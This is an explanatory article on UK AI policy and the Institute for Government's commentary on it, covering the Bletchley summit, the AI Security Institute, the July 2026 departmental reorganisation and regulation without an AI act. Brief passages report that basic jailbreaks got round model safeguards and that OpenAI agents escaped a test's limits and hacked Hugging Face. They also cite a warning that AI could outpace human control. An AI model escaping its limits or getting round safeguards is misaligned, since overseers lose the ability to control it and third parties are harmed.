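# The Institute for Government on UK AI policy: the Bletchley Park summit, the AI Safety Institute, regulation and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

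## The Institute for Government and the bodies that run UK AI policy

The Institute for Government (IfG) is a think tank in Westminster, London, with about 50 staff, that studies how well British government works. Since October 2023 its staff have written about artificial intelligence (AI) policy under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak held an international summit on AI safety and founded a body to test advanced models. Keir Starmer's government published a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, abolished the department in charge of AI and moved that responsibility to the centre of government.

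The Institute for Government (IfG) aims to "make UK government more effective", according to its *Mission* page. Its *Careers* page describes its subject as the structures and processes of government, where other think tanks more often take up specific policies. Its work on AI therefore covers which department is in charge, whether that department has the people and the data, and whether regulators can keep up. The IfG has published far less on how dangerous the most capable models are or what limits the law should set on them.

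David Sainsbury set up the Institute for Government (IfG), and most of its money comes from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which he also established. Gatsby's core grant for 2021/22 was £4.6 million, according to the IfG's *Funding* page. 360Giving's grants database records £44.5 million in grants to the IfG between June 2008 and January 2024, of which £43.9 million, or about 99%, came from Gatsby. Companies and consultancies also pay for particular research projects and events. The IfG says that it controls the scope, content and conclusions of this work, and that it does not charge politicians in government or opposition for working with them directly. It has cross-party governance, and its charitable objectives require it to work on a non-party basis.

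One of these partnerships, with the technology consultancy Scott Logic, concerns AI. The IfG held two private roundtables with Scott Logic on AI in central government and then a public event, which Connected by Data's *How should government use AI?* (2024) dates to 11 September 2024. A technology consultancy has an obvious interest in the subject, which matters when reading what came out of the roundtables.

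### What the institute publishes

On its *Our work* page, the Institute for Government (IfG) distinguishes its evidence-based research from its "snap commentary" at moments such as elections and reshuffles. Much of its writing on AI is commentary, so how much weight a claim deserves depends a good deal on whether it appeared in research or commentary.

Explainers are footnoted guides to how something works. The main one on AI regulation is unsigned, so its judgements are the institute's. Comment pieces are short, quick and signed, and although their writers often use "we", the argument is mainly their own. Insight papers are longer essays, and the one on AI in policy making ends with a note that "all views are the author's alone". *Whitehall Monitor*, the annual report on the civil service, which the institute calls its flagship, is written by a team and based on data, so it carries the most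 weight of the institute's regular publications on the subject. Guests on the podcast, *Inside Briefing*, speak for themselves.

The main IfG publications on UK AI policy, and on the departments that run it, came out in this order:

- October 2023: *Artificial intelligence: how is the government approaching regulation?*, an unsigned explainer, with a companion on definitions and public services.
- 26 October 2023: Matthew Gill, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment from the week before the summit.
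- November 2023: Gill, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment from the week after it.
- 2024: the final report of the Commission on the Centre of Government, the IfG's inquiry into No 10 and the Cabinet Office.
- About the start of September 2024: Sameer Aiyar-Majeed and Matthew Gill, *Whitehall and AI*, a comment drawing on the Scott Logic roundtables.
- Early 2025: *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an insight paper.
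- 16 July 2025: *Rewiring government*, an insight paper on Starmer's promise to "rewire the state".
- 13 January 2026: *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, by Hannah Keenan, Heloise Dunlop, Jack Worlidge and others.
- June 2026: Thomas Pope and Hannah Keenan, *Andy Burnham must sort out the centre of government on day one*, a comment.
- July 2026: *Burnham's OPMC creation follows IfG's Commission on the Centre of Government recommendations*, a press release; Alex Thomas, *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, a comment; and Heloise Dunlop, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment.
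- Late July 2026: *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, a joint piece by IfG experts.
- December 2026: *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, an episode of *Inside Briefing* with Alex Hern of *The Economist*, on how a prime minister might prepare for the next AI shock.

### State capacity

Most of these pieces deal with state capacity, which is government's ability to carry out what it decides through its staff, skills, data, money, systems and coordination. Old computer systems are one result of lacking it, and Aiyar-Majeed and Gill take two examples from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The Pension Services Computer System, which manages records of around £104 billion in pension payments, dates from 1988. The Police National Computer, the main database of criminal records, dates from 1974.

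These legacy IT systems hold data that officials struggle to extract, share and use. AI tools need that data for training and to operate. A minister can therefore promise that AI will speed up a service but be unable to deliver because nobody can extract the records in usable form. Replacing the old systems is slow, expensive and risky, so each government has reason to leave it to the next. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill could not tell whether AI would finally prompt ministers to replace these systems or serve as a "sticking plaster" that let them delay again.

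### Who ran AI policy under Sunak and Starmer

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and it led on AI policy until July 2026. Other parts of government were involved throughout. The Institute for Government's October 2023 explainer listed No 10 (the prime minister's office), the Treasury, the Foreign Office for international negotiations, and, chiefly for national security, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. DSIT contained the Office for AI, which oversaw the government's AI strategy, and the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The taskforce worked closely with No 10's data unit.

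Alongside these bodies, regulators with existing powers in their own fields were issuing their own guidance on AI. Four of them worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection, and Ofcom, which covers communications. The health service had its own process for assessing AI in healthcare, while the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agency GCHQ each had an AI strategy. The IfG described the result for developers as a "complex, multi-layered set of guidelines and regulation".

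Under Sunak, the Cabinet Office led separate work on the government's own use of AI. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds digital products for use across government. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) makes AI tools for officials. These include Redbox, which summarises documents and had more than 1,000 users by early 2025, and Consult, which groups responses to public consultations.

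In July 2024 Starmer's new government moved three bodies into DSIT: GDS, i.AI and the Central Digital and Data Office, which wrote the rules for officials' use of AI. By early 2025 i.AI had become part of GDS. In June 2025 Starmer also gave DSIT responsibility for public sector cyber security (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). DSIT was now responsible for AI strategy and the testing of advanced models, and employed the engineers who built the government's tools.

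Aiyar-Majeed and Gill thought the enlarged DSIT "could be a sensible locus" for deciding which AI pilots to expand, but said it would have to build up the authority to tell other departments what to do, because it stood outside the traditional centre of government.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

A British prime minister can create, rename or close a department almost at will. In *The Moving Ministry*, the academic Rainer Kattel (2026) contrasts this with continental European states, where the law sets the structure of ministries and changing it can take years. Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the same day.

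*Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, sets out where each function went. It announced an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which brings together No 10, a new "No.10 North" for devolution and regional growth, and the core Cabinet Office teams that serve the prime minister and cabinet. Science and innovation went to the former business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). According to City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*, DBIST also received the research funder UK Research and Innovation and the Sovereign AI Fund. Telecoms, online safety and GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and i.AI went with GDS.

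| Function | Under Sunak | Under Starmer | Under Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | DSIT | OPMC and Cabinet Office |
| Testing of advanced models | DSIT | DSIT | OPMC |
| GDS and i.AI | Cabinet Office | DSIT | DCMS |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | DSIT | DBIST |
| Telecoms and online safety | DSIT | DSIT | DCMS |

AI strategy is listed twice because the official documents are somewhat imprecise about which body is responsible for it. The fact sheet assigned AI strategy, public sector adoption and AISI to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the Cabinet Office press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed AISI in the OPMC and gave the direction of AI strategy to a new AI Taskforce there.

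The Taskforce also leads on AI adoption across the public sector. Ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit with direct access to the prime minister. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and science minister until that week. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT before the change, leads it as minister for AI. According to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026), Narayan is the first AI minister to attend cabinet, which is less than full membership. Government Transformation's *Monthly recap* lists the minister's brief, which includes AI policy, data infrastructure, AI growth zones, AI for science and adoption across the economy.

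The reporting lines are complicated. Vallance reports to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as cabinet secretary heads the civil service, and it comes under Louise Haigh, the senior minister in the OPMC. In August the government named Ollie Ilott as director general, a very senior grade of official, to run the Taskforce day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

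### The IfG's verdict

The IfG had asked for the new centre, but not for the end of DSIT. Its Commission on the Centre of Government concluded in 2024 that No 10 was "underpowered but compulsively involved in detail" and the Cabinet Office "bloated and unfocused". It proposed replacing them with two new departments, one to support the prime minister and cabinet and the other to run the civil service. In June 2026 Pope and Keenan pressed Burnham to act on day one, arguing that a prime minister who stalled would end up doing nothing. When Burnham did act, the IfG's chief executive, Hannah White, called it "excellent news" in the institute's press release. Her praise carries somewhat less weight because she was welcoming the institute's own proposal.

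Thomas was more guarded. He saw abolishing the Cabinet Office as the point of the reform, because it would force a decision about what really has to sit beside the prime minister. Burnham kept a smaller Cabinet Office, and Thomas feared the reform would amount to "a branding exercise". He did not discuss AI, but AISI's two official addresses are a fair example of the muddle he had in mind.

The IfG opposed the break-up of DSIT. "This machinery of government change is a mistake," wrote Dunlop. She thought the department had been a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, since it grouped related subjects and could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. She conceded that DSIT had struggled for influence at first and that absorbing the digital teams had caused trouble with senior recruitment, but she argued that Burnham should have given it more backing.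 Breaking it up meant paying for a second reorganisation just as the disruption from the first had ended. Dunlop wrote that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Pope and Keenan had put the cost of past changes at between £15 million and £175 million, excluding lost productivity. Neither figure is an estimate for DSIT.

Her most specific objection is that the AI minister, Narayan, has a post split between the Cabinet Office and DBIST, while GDS and i.AI are in neither. The minister responsible for getting AI into public services therefore does not directly manage the engineers who build the tools. This seems the hardest of her points to answer. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre would speed up its adoption, because GDS had struggled to change government from the Cabinet Office. That argument is weaker, because a taskforce whose chair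 answers to the prime minister may fare differently, and Dunlop admitted that DSIT lacked clout.

Other observers also worried about splitting DSIT's work among departments. Chi Onwurah, a parliamentary committee chair, warned that the departments inheriting it might lack the capacity to give it proper attention, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*, an opinion piece, called the new arrangement "a mess".

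By the end of July the Institute for Government's experts had collectively taken a milder position and did not repeat the word "mistake". They saw Narayan's attendance at cabinet as a sign that Burnham was treating AI as a strategic priority, and they welcomed the number of ministers who had kept related jobs. They repeated Dunlop's warning about uncertainty and her call for clearer responsibilities. They also found the division of work between ministers unclear and called Vallance's appointment "an added layer of complexity".

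The reorganisation is in tension with the IfG's earlier advice. The commission's first principle was "Only do what can only be done at the centre", and a month before the reorganisation Pope and Keenan had complained that the Cabinet Office "has accumulated functions and taskforces hand over fist". Burnham then added an AI Taskforce and a model-testing body, AISI, to the centre. A strategy that binds every department plausibly belongs there, but AISI is harder to justify on the IfG's own principle, since its specialists had worked from DSIT since 2023. The IfG's press release, its two comments and its joint review of the new government do not address this tension or mention AISI.

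## The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, attended. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and a Chinese delegation also attended.

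The governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) puts the number of signatory countries at 28, including the US and China. A smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, to work together on safety tests of new models. This agreement was voluntary, so a company could legally withhold a model.

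The summit also led to two lasting projects. One was a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which the UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, to lead. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The other was the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a permanent body that replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce.

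### Gill's verdict

A week before the summit, Matthew Gill of the IfG had called it a "bold gamble". A week after it, Gill judged that the gamble had paid off, and he reached that verdict by setting the bar fairly low. Sunak had organised the event quickly. Important guests confirmed very late, the US had been assertive enough beforehand to make Britain look lightweight, and China's attendance could have caused a row. Against that background Gill counted five concrete announcements:

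- an agreement that governments would test AI models and developers would submit them
- a permanent AI Safety Institute in the UK, which would work with others, including one that the US had announced the same week
- an international panel to advise on the risks of frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
- the "State of the Science" report, which the panel would support
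- further summits, with other countries as hosts.

He wrote that two weeks earlier this would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", so it deserved to count as a success despite its limited focus.

The list is somewhat generous. Its third and fourth items are nearly the same thing, since the advisory panel exists to support Bengio's report, according to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for the new body. The first item also makes the agreement sound firmer than it was, although Gill describes the arrangements as voluntary later in the piece.

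His second measure of success was press coverage. Sunak had said before the summit that the overarching risk was a loss of public trust in AI, which would deny people its benefits. Prime-time news about driverless cars and possible cures for cancer, with little about people losing their purpose, was therefore "a clear win". Press coverage is a reasonable test of whether Sunak got what he wanted, but an odd one for a safety summit, because coverage can be cheerful even when there has been no progress on the risks.

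Gill's sharpest criticism concerned Sunak's interview with Musk, which went out on Musk's own social media channel. Sunak did not challenge Musk's claims that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship, and then sought Musk's approval for inviting China. Gill wrote that this might seem to an outsider "to devalue the office of PM". He asked whether No 10 had needed to give up so much control of the framing to get the interview. He saw the same deference in how other countries had treated Britain, whose hopes of global leadership "were humoured as much as embraced", and he doubted that they would humour Britain again.

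Gill therefore forecast in a subheading that the "high point of UK influence in AI may already have passed". South Korea and France were to host the next summits, and the US and Europe could soon replace voluntary testing with legal requirements. Most of the leading companies were American, and China had greater economic power than Britain. Leaving the EU had freed Britain to offer a more flexible alternative to European rules, but that alternative would have less influence from outside the bloc. Gill advised Britain to keep "an influential and constructive seat at the table" and give up any idea of dominating. He also thought that technical and commercial forces drove AI far more than politics did, and that all governments were "still playing catch-up".

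Other verdicts were less balanced. A *Guardian* piece of 3 November, which Gill cites, described Sunak as "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope". By contrast, AISI's chair wrote in its May 2024 progress report that the summit had "laid the foundations for the future international governance of AI". The chair was not a neutral judge, since the summit had turned a temporary taskforce into a permanent institute.

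### Britain's influence after Bletchley

Gill was largely right about the summits. Britain co-hosted the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, but after that other countries took the lead. Britain and the US declined to sign the closing declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and India hosted the following summit in 2026.

The projects that Bletchley started lasted better. An interim version of Bengio's report came out the week before the Seoul summit. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations took part, and AISI provided the secretariat. In April 2024, AISI signed an agreement with its US counterpart to work together on testing, standards and research. The next month it announced a partnership with Canada's institute and an office in San Francisco.

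Other governments also copied the institution itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Gill did not really consider this kind of influence in his forecast. He was thinking about who would write the rules for AI, where Britain's prospects did look poor. AISI gave Britain something else to offer because its staff could test the models and explain to other governments how to do it.

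Andy Burnham now wants to turn that expertise into an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the presidency changes hands, and offers AISI's expertise to other countries. The presidency rotates, so holding it is not evidence of influence. A compact that the US and China both signed would be strong evidence against Gill's forecast, but nobody has agreed one yet.

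### How the government built AISI

AISI is one of the clearer cases of the British state acquiring a capacity it lacked. When its chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, DSIT employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state on AI policy. AISI reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its advisory board included Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The chair called the organisation "a startup inside the government" but did not describe the bureaucracy it had overcome.

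The founding paper gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test advanced models, research AI safety and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two main reasons for the state to do this work itself. The first was that companies tested their own models without a common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. The second was that some tests required secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only governments could supply.

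The paper also limited AISI's role. AISI would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would provide early warnings, and companies and ministers would be responsible for acting on them. The department accepted that tests might fail to find the full extent of a model's abilities.

AISI published its first results in May 2024, from tests it had run the month before on models that were already public. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the models' safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously. AISI found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked. It also released Inspect, the software it used for such tests, for anyone to use for free. By then it had tested one frontier model before its release.

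Hiring was the difficult part, as it usually is when the civil service wants scarce technical skills. Appointments normally require fair and open competition, but the researchers AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission and AISI dealt with this. The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can legally exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the Commission piloted what it calls "Class Approvals". These let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role without a full competition, provided that candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used the exemptions.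 Once satisfied, the Commission raised the number allowed, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations.

The government therefore hired its specialists through a supervised exception to its own rules. This is encouraging for other teams with urgent needs, but the ordinary process remains as slow as before. The Commission was also describing its own success, and it gave no figures for how many people AISI hired this way or how long they stayed. Retention matters because these exceptions are meant to bring in skills for a fixed period. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also praise AISI for attracting top technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay, but their source is the Commission's article, so this is not separate evidence.

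AISI has clearly grown. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that it had more than 100 technical specialists. That is roughly triple the number of "technical researchers" it had in 2024, though the newer category may be wider. AISI lost a full-time leader at the end of September, when Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, stepped back as chief technology officer for personal reasons before becoming vice-chair.

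### From safety to security

Keir Starmer's government renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, explained the change to MPs ten days later in a statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on", and that its work centred on serious risks rather than on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. These risks included help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with defence and intelligence bodies.

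The word "always" is hard to reconcile with AISI's founding paper, in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made "societal impacts" one of four priorities for testing and gave biased outputs and systemic discrimination as examples. The department also stated that both safety and security were in scope. The renaming therefore narrowed AISI's remit, at least on paper, whatever its researchers had been working on.

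It did not remove the most worrying safety question, whether people could lose control of an AI system. Kyle's statement accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Some research on AI's effects on society also continued. The AI Security Institute (AISI) features on its website a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. It also features a comparison of models' hacking abilities, in which AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters because AISI works mainly by testing closed models before release, and similar abilities become freely available soon afterwards.

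### Access and money

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but write that this way of working "has been under threat" because it relies on the companies' goodwill. They want AISI to prove its value beyond its relationships with the frontier companies.

Narayan's account to Parliament in October 2026 supports their concern. The minister said the government had spent the past few weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Those efforts ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, at least for the time being, and AISI was testing new models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the government's access is not secure if it has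 to lobby for it at that level. The US government's role also supports Gill's point in 2023 that Britain's position would depend on the country where most of the companies are based.

Pressure for firmer measures has grown within the UK. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI's position as delicate as calls for regulation increased. AISI needs the AI companies' cooperation, but its findings may be used to argue for laws that the companies do not want.

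AISI's cost is harder to establish. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the 2026 Budget provided a further £500 million for testing frontier models, but the money also has to cover cyber defence and the protection of public bodies such as schools and hospitals. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Neither figure separates out AISI's share.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

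AISI's directors warned Burnham about the pace of AI development in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He read from it the next day before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and published it that afternoon.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the exchange, in which Byrne, an MP, asked the questions on AI. In the first passage that Burnham read out, the directors wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI without any human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, which gave their conclusion,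 they said they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a further passage, in which the directors saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

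This is a careful warning, but public accounts of it were less careful. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own, spoken between the two quotations. Burnham also spoke of "a dangerous tipping point", which is stronger than anything in the passages read to the committee.

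Burnham's response had four principles. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister.

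All this still depended on the companies' consent. The government asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, much as Sunak had at Bletchley. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really go along with the four principles. Burnham answered that some people in the industry were themselves worried and had said that intervention was needed, which may be true but leaves open what happens when a company refuses.

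The episode shows what the government gained by building AISI. In June 2023 DSIT had one AI researcher to consult. By November 2026 a prime minister could get a technical assessment from the state's own specialists and change the government's public position within a day, although conversations with company leaders had also influenced Burnham. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding AISI and called it "a global asset".

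### The IfG on AISI and the next AI shock

The IfG has written very little about AISI. Gill's comment mentioned the new institute in one item of a list of five, and none of the IfG's main publications on AI policy is about it. This is surprising, because AISI recruited scarce specialists quickly, kept the confidence of three prime ministers and moved to the centre of government in July 2026. A study of how it did this, and whether other teams could do the same, would suit the IfG better than most subjects in AI safety.

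By early December 2026 the IfG was paying more attention to AI risk in general. Its comment piece *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* covers how Burnham's government can handle the risks of AI. The IfG also gave an episode of its weekly podcast, *Inside Briefing*, to how Burnham could prepare for another AI shock, with the journalist Alex Hern as guest.

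## Regulating AI without an AI act

Companies can refuse to let AISI test their models because no British law requires them to agree. In a March 2023 white paper (a formal statement of policy), Rishi Sunak's government decided against a general AI law and a new AI regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions and seek redress. The IfG calls this "activity-based" regulation because the rules depend on what someone uses AI to do.

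The principles had no legal force of their own. Regulators could use only the powers that Parliament had already given them, so a principle had the most effect where an existing law supported it. The government planned central functions to monitor risks across the economy, help regulators build expertise and look for gaps between their remits. It expected to have to strengthen regulators' powers at some point, but left that until Parliament had time.

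### One AI tool in a bank and a hospital

Suppose a software firm builds an assistant on a general-purpose model from a large American developer. A bank uses the assistant to read loan applications and recommend decisions, and a hospital uses it to summarise medical records and suggest which patients doctors should see first.

The Financial Conduct Authority would ask whether the bank was treating customers fairly. At the hospital, the health service would apply its own AI safety and ethics checks, and the medicines and devices regulator would step in if the assistant counted as a medical device. The Information Commissioner's Office would have an interest in both because both handle personal data. This approach has considerable merit, since a bad summary does different harm in a hospital than in a bank, and people who know each field are best placed to judge it.

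But suppose the bank and the hospital both make mistakes because the underlying model invents details. The financial regulator can act against the bank, and the health bodies can act against the hospital. Neither has an obvious power to make the developer fix the model or disclose its testing methods. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, explains why. Many regulators are equipped to examine a technology only when someone sells or uses it, but the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other firms build products, are several steps removed from that sale or use. Responsibility may then fall on the organisation using the tool, which is often the one least able to correct it.

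Data protection law can still apply to the developer, and the Competition and Markets Authority had already begun to study foundation models. But neither the data protection regulator nor the Competition and Markets Authority has a general remit for model safety.

Some users of the assistant would face little oversight from regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, that much of retail is unregulated, and that an uneven network of bodies oversees schools and the police. An employer who used the assistant to sift job applications would still have to obey equality and data protection law, but no specialist regulator would oversee this use.

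### The IfG's explainer

In its October 2023 explainer, the Institute for Government largely took the government's approach as given and asked whether the state could make it work. Its main concern was expertise. It wrote that the approach "relies on individual regulators all maintaining internal expertise" and keeping up as models become more capable. That is a lot to require of every regulator. A large financial regulator can probably hire people who understand the assistant in the example, but a small regulator may have nobody who does.

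The central functions were supposed to help with this, but the IfG thought it was "not yet clear" that they would amount to a unit with enough skill and authority to support the regulators and coordinate their work. The government had conceded that it might need to do more, either by strengthening the forum in which the four main digital regulators cooperate or by building a new centre of expertise.

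The sums involved suggest this doubt was reasonable. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute had estimated that regulation in fields such as civil aviation, nuclear power and medicines costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and that AI would need similar funding. The IfG also worried about the companies that had to follow the resulting "complex, multi-layered" guidance. It thought a planned advisory service for innovators should make the rules easier to navigate.

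The IfG was more pessimistic about international rules. It warned that AI could repeat the mistake made with social media, where individual technology firms influenced the early rules, which protected platforms from liability for what their users posted, and governments later found it hard to regulate online harms. The comparison is useful but inexact, because Britain gave AI developers no such immunity and only refrained from putting new duties on them. Parliament can add duties later without first removing a protection, although companies will resist harder once they have built a business around the existing rules.

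The explainer then compared Britain with the European Union, which was still negotiating its AI Act. The EU planned strict controls and transparency requirements for "high risk" AI and lighter ones for "limited risk" AI. The IfG expected most general-purpose AI to be classed as high risk, which would require developers to report in detail on how they trained their models. The EU later wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, but the IfG was right about the main contrast with Britain, which was that the EU would put duties on the developers of models as well as on those who use them. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the same comparison and proposes that Britain set up a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI.

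The IfG also warned that Britain could lose influence over international rules by going its own way. The EU and the US were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, which they planned to take through the G7, and Britain might have less say if they succeeded. But the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights suggested that the US might move towards principles like Britain's.

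In its explainer, the IfG concluded that Britain's separate approach "could be advantageous" if the government balanced innovation against safety. It mentioned agility, the usual argument for this approach, only as a government aim. The IfG did not say whether Britain should have an AI act, and dealt almost entirely with whether regulators could cope.

### Legislating early or waiting

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have a legal duty to have regard to the five principles, but it saw that such a duty could be nearly worthless alone, because a regulator could comply by telling ministers that it had thought about the principles. It therefore proposed that regulators also report their progress to Parliament against fixed measures and publish data on how well the system was reducing risks.

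Even that would not reach the developer in the example, so the institute also asked the government to consider powers to demand information from AI companies and to impose safety requirements before a product goes on sale. It recommended mandatory reporting by foundation-model developers that operate in Britain or sell to British organisations. It argued that international agreements were unlikely to prevent harm unless domestic law gave companies a reason to change their behaviour.

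The government set out its case for waiting in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. It argued that if it acted before it properly understood the risks, Britain would lose some of the benefits of AI and find it harder to adapt to new dangers. In the meantime it set up a team to assess risks across sectors and asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

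However, DSIT accepted that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required" in every country, and it made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. By early 2024, the government and its critics agreed that the law would eventually have to regulate developers, but disagreed about when.

Waiting makes sense for detailed technical rules, since a law written around the chatbots of 2023 might have been a poor fit for the autonomous agents of 2026. The case for waiting is much weaker against the institute's more modest proposals. A government can require companies to report incidents or answer questions before it fully understands a risk, and their answers would be one of the quicker ways to improve its understanding.

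### Labour's promise to legislate

Labour came to power in July 2024 committed to going further. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as the lawyers Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The wording was cautious, with no named bill or date.

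The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained 37 bills but no AI bill. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described an AI bill as "conspicuously absent" in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The government had spread measures affecting AI across other legislation. Tarre (2026), in *UK outlines cyber & AI regulatory overhaul in King's Speech*, lists changes to the Computer Misuse Act, a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a Regulating for Growth Bill that covers AI. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) also found targeted reforms but no single bill on AI or technology.

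The Institute for Government's *Ten things we learned from the King's Speech 2026* (2026) found very little missing from the programme. It picked out welfare reform and online child exploitation as omissions, but did not mention AI. With 37 bills to cover, it was bound to leave some things out. Even so, a government promising a law in one King's Speech and leaving it out of the next is the kind of thing the IfG exists to notice.

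Parliament has passed narrower laws that affect AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a legal framework for self-driving vehicles. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create fake intimate images of adults, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. These laws follow the white paper's approach of regulating particular uses of the technology.

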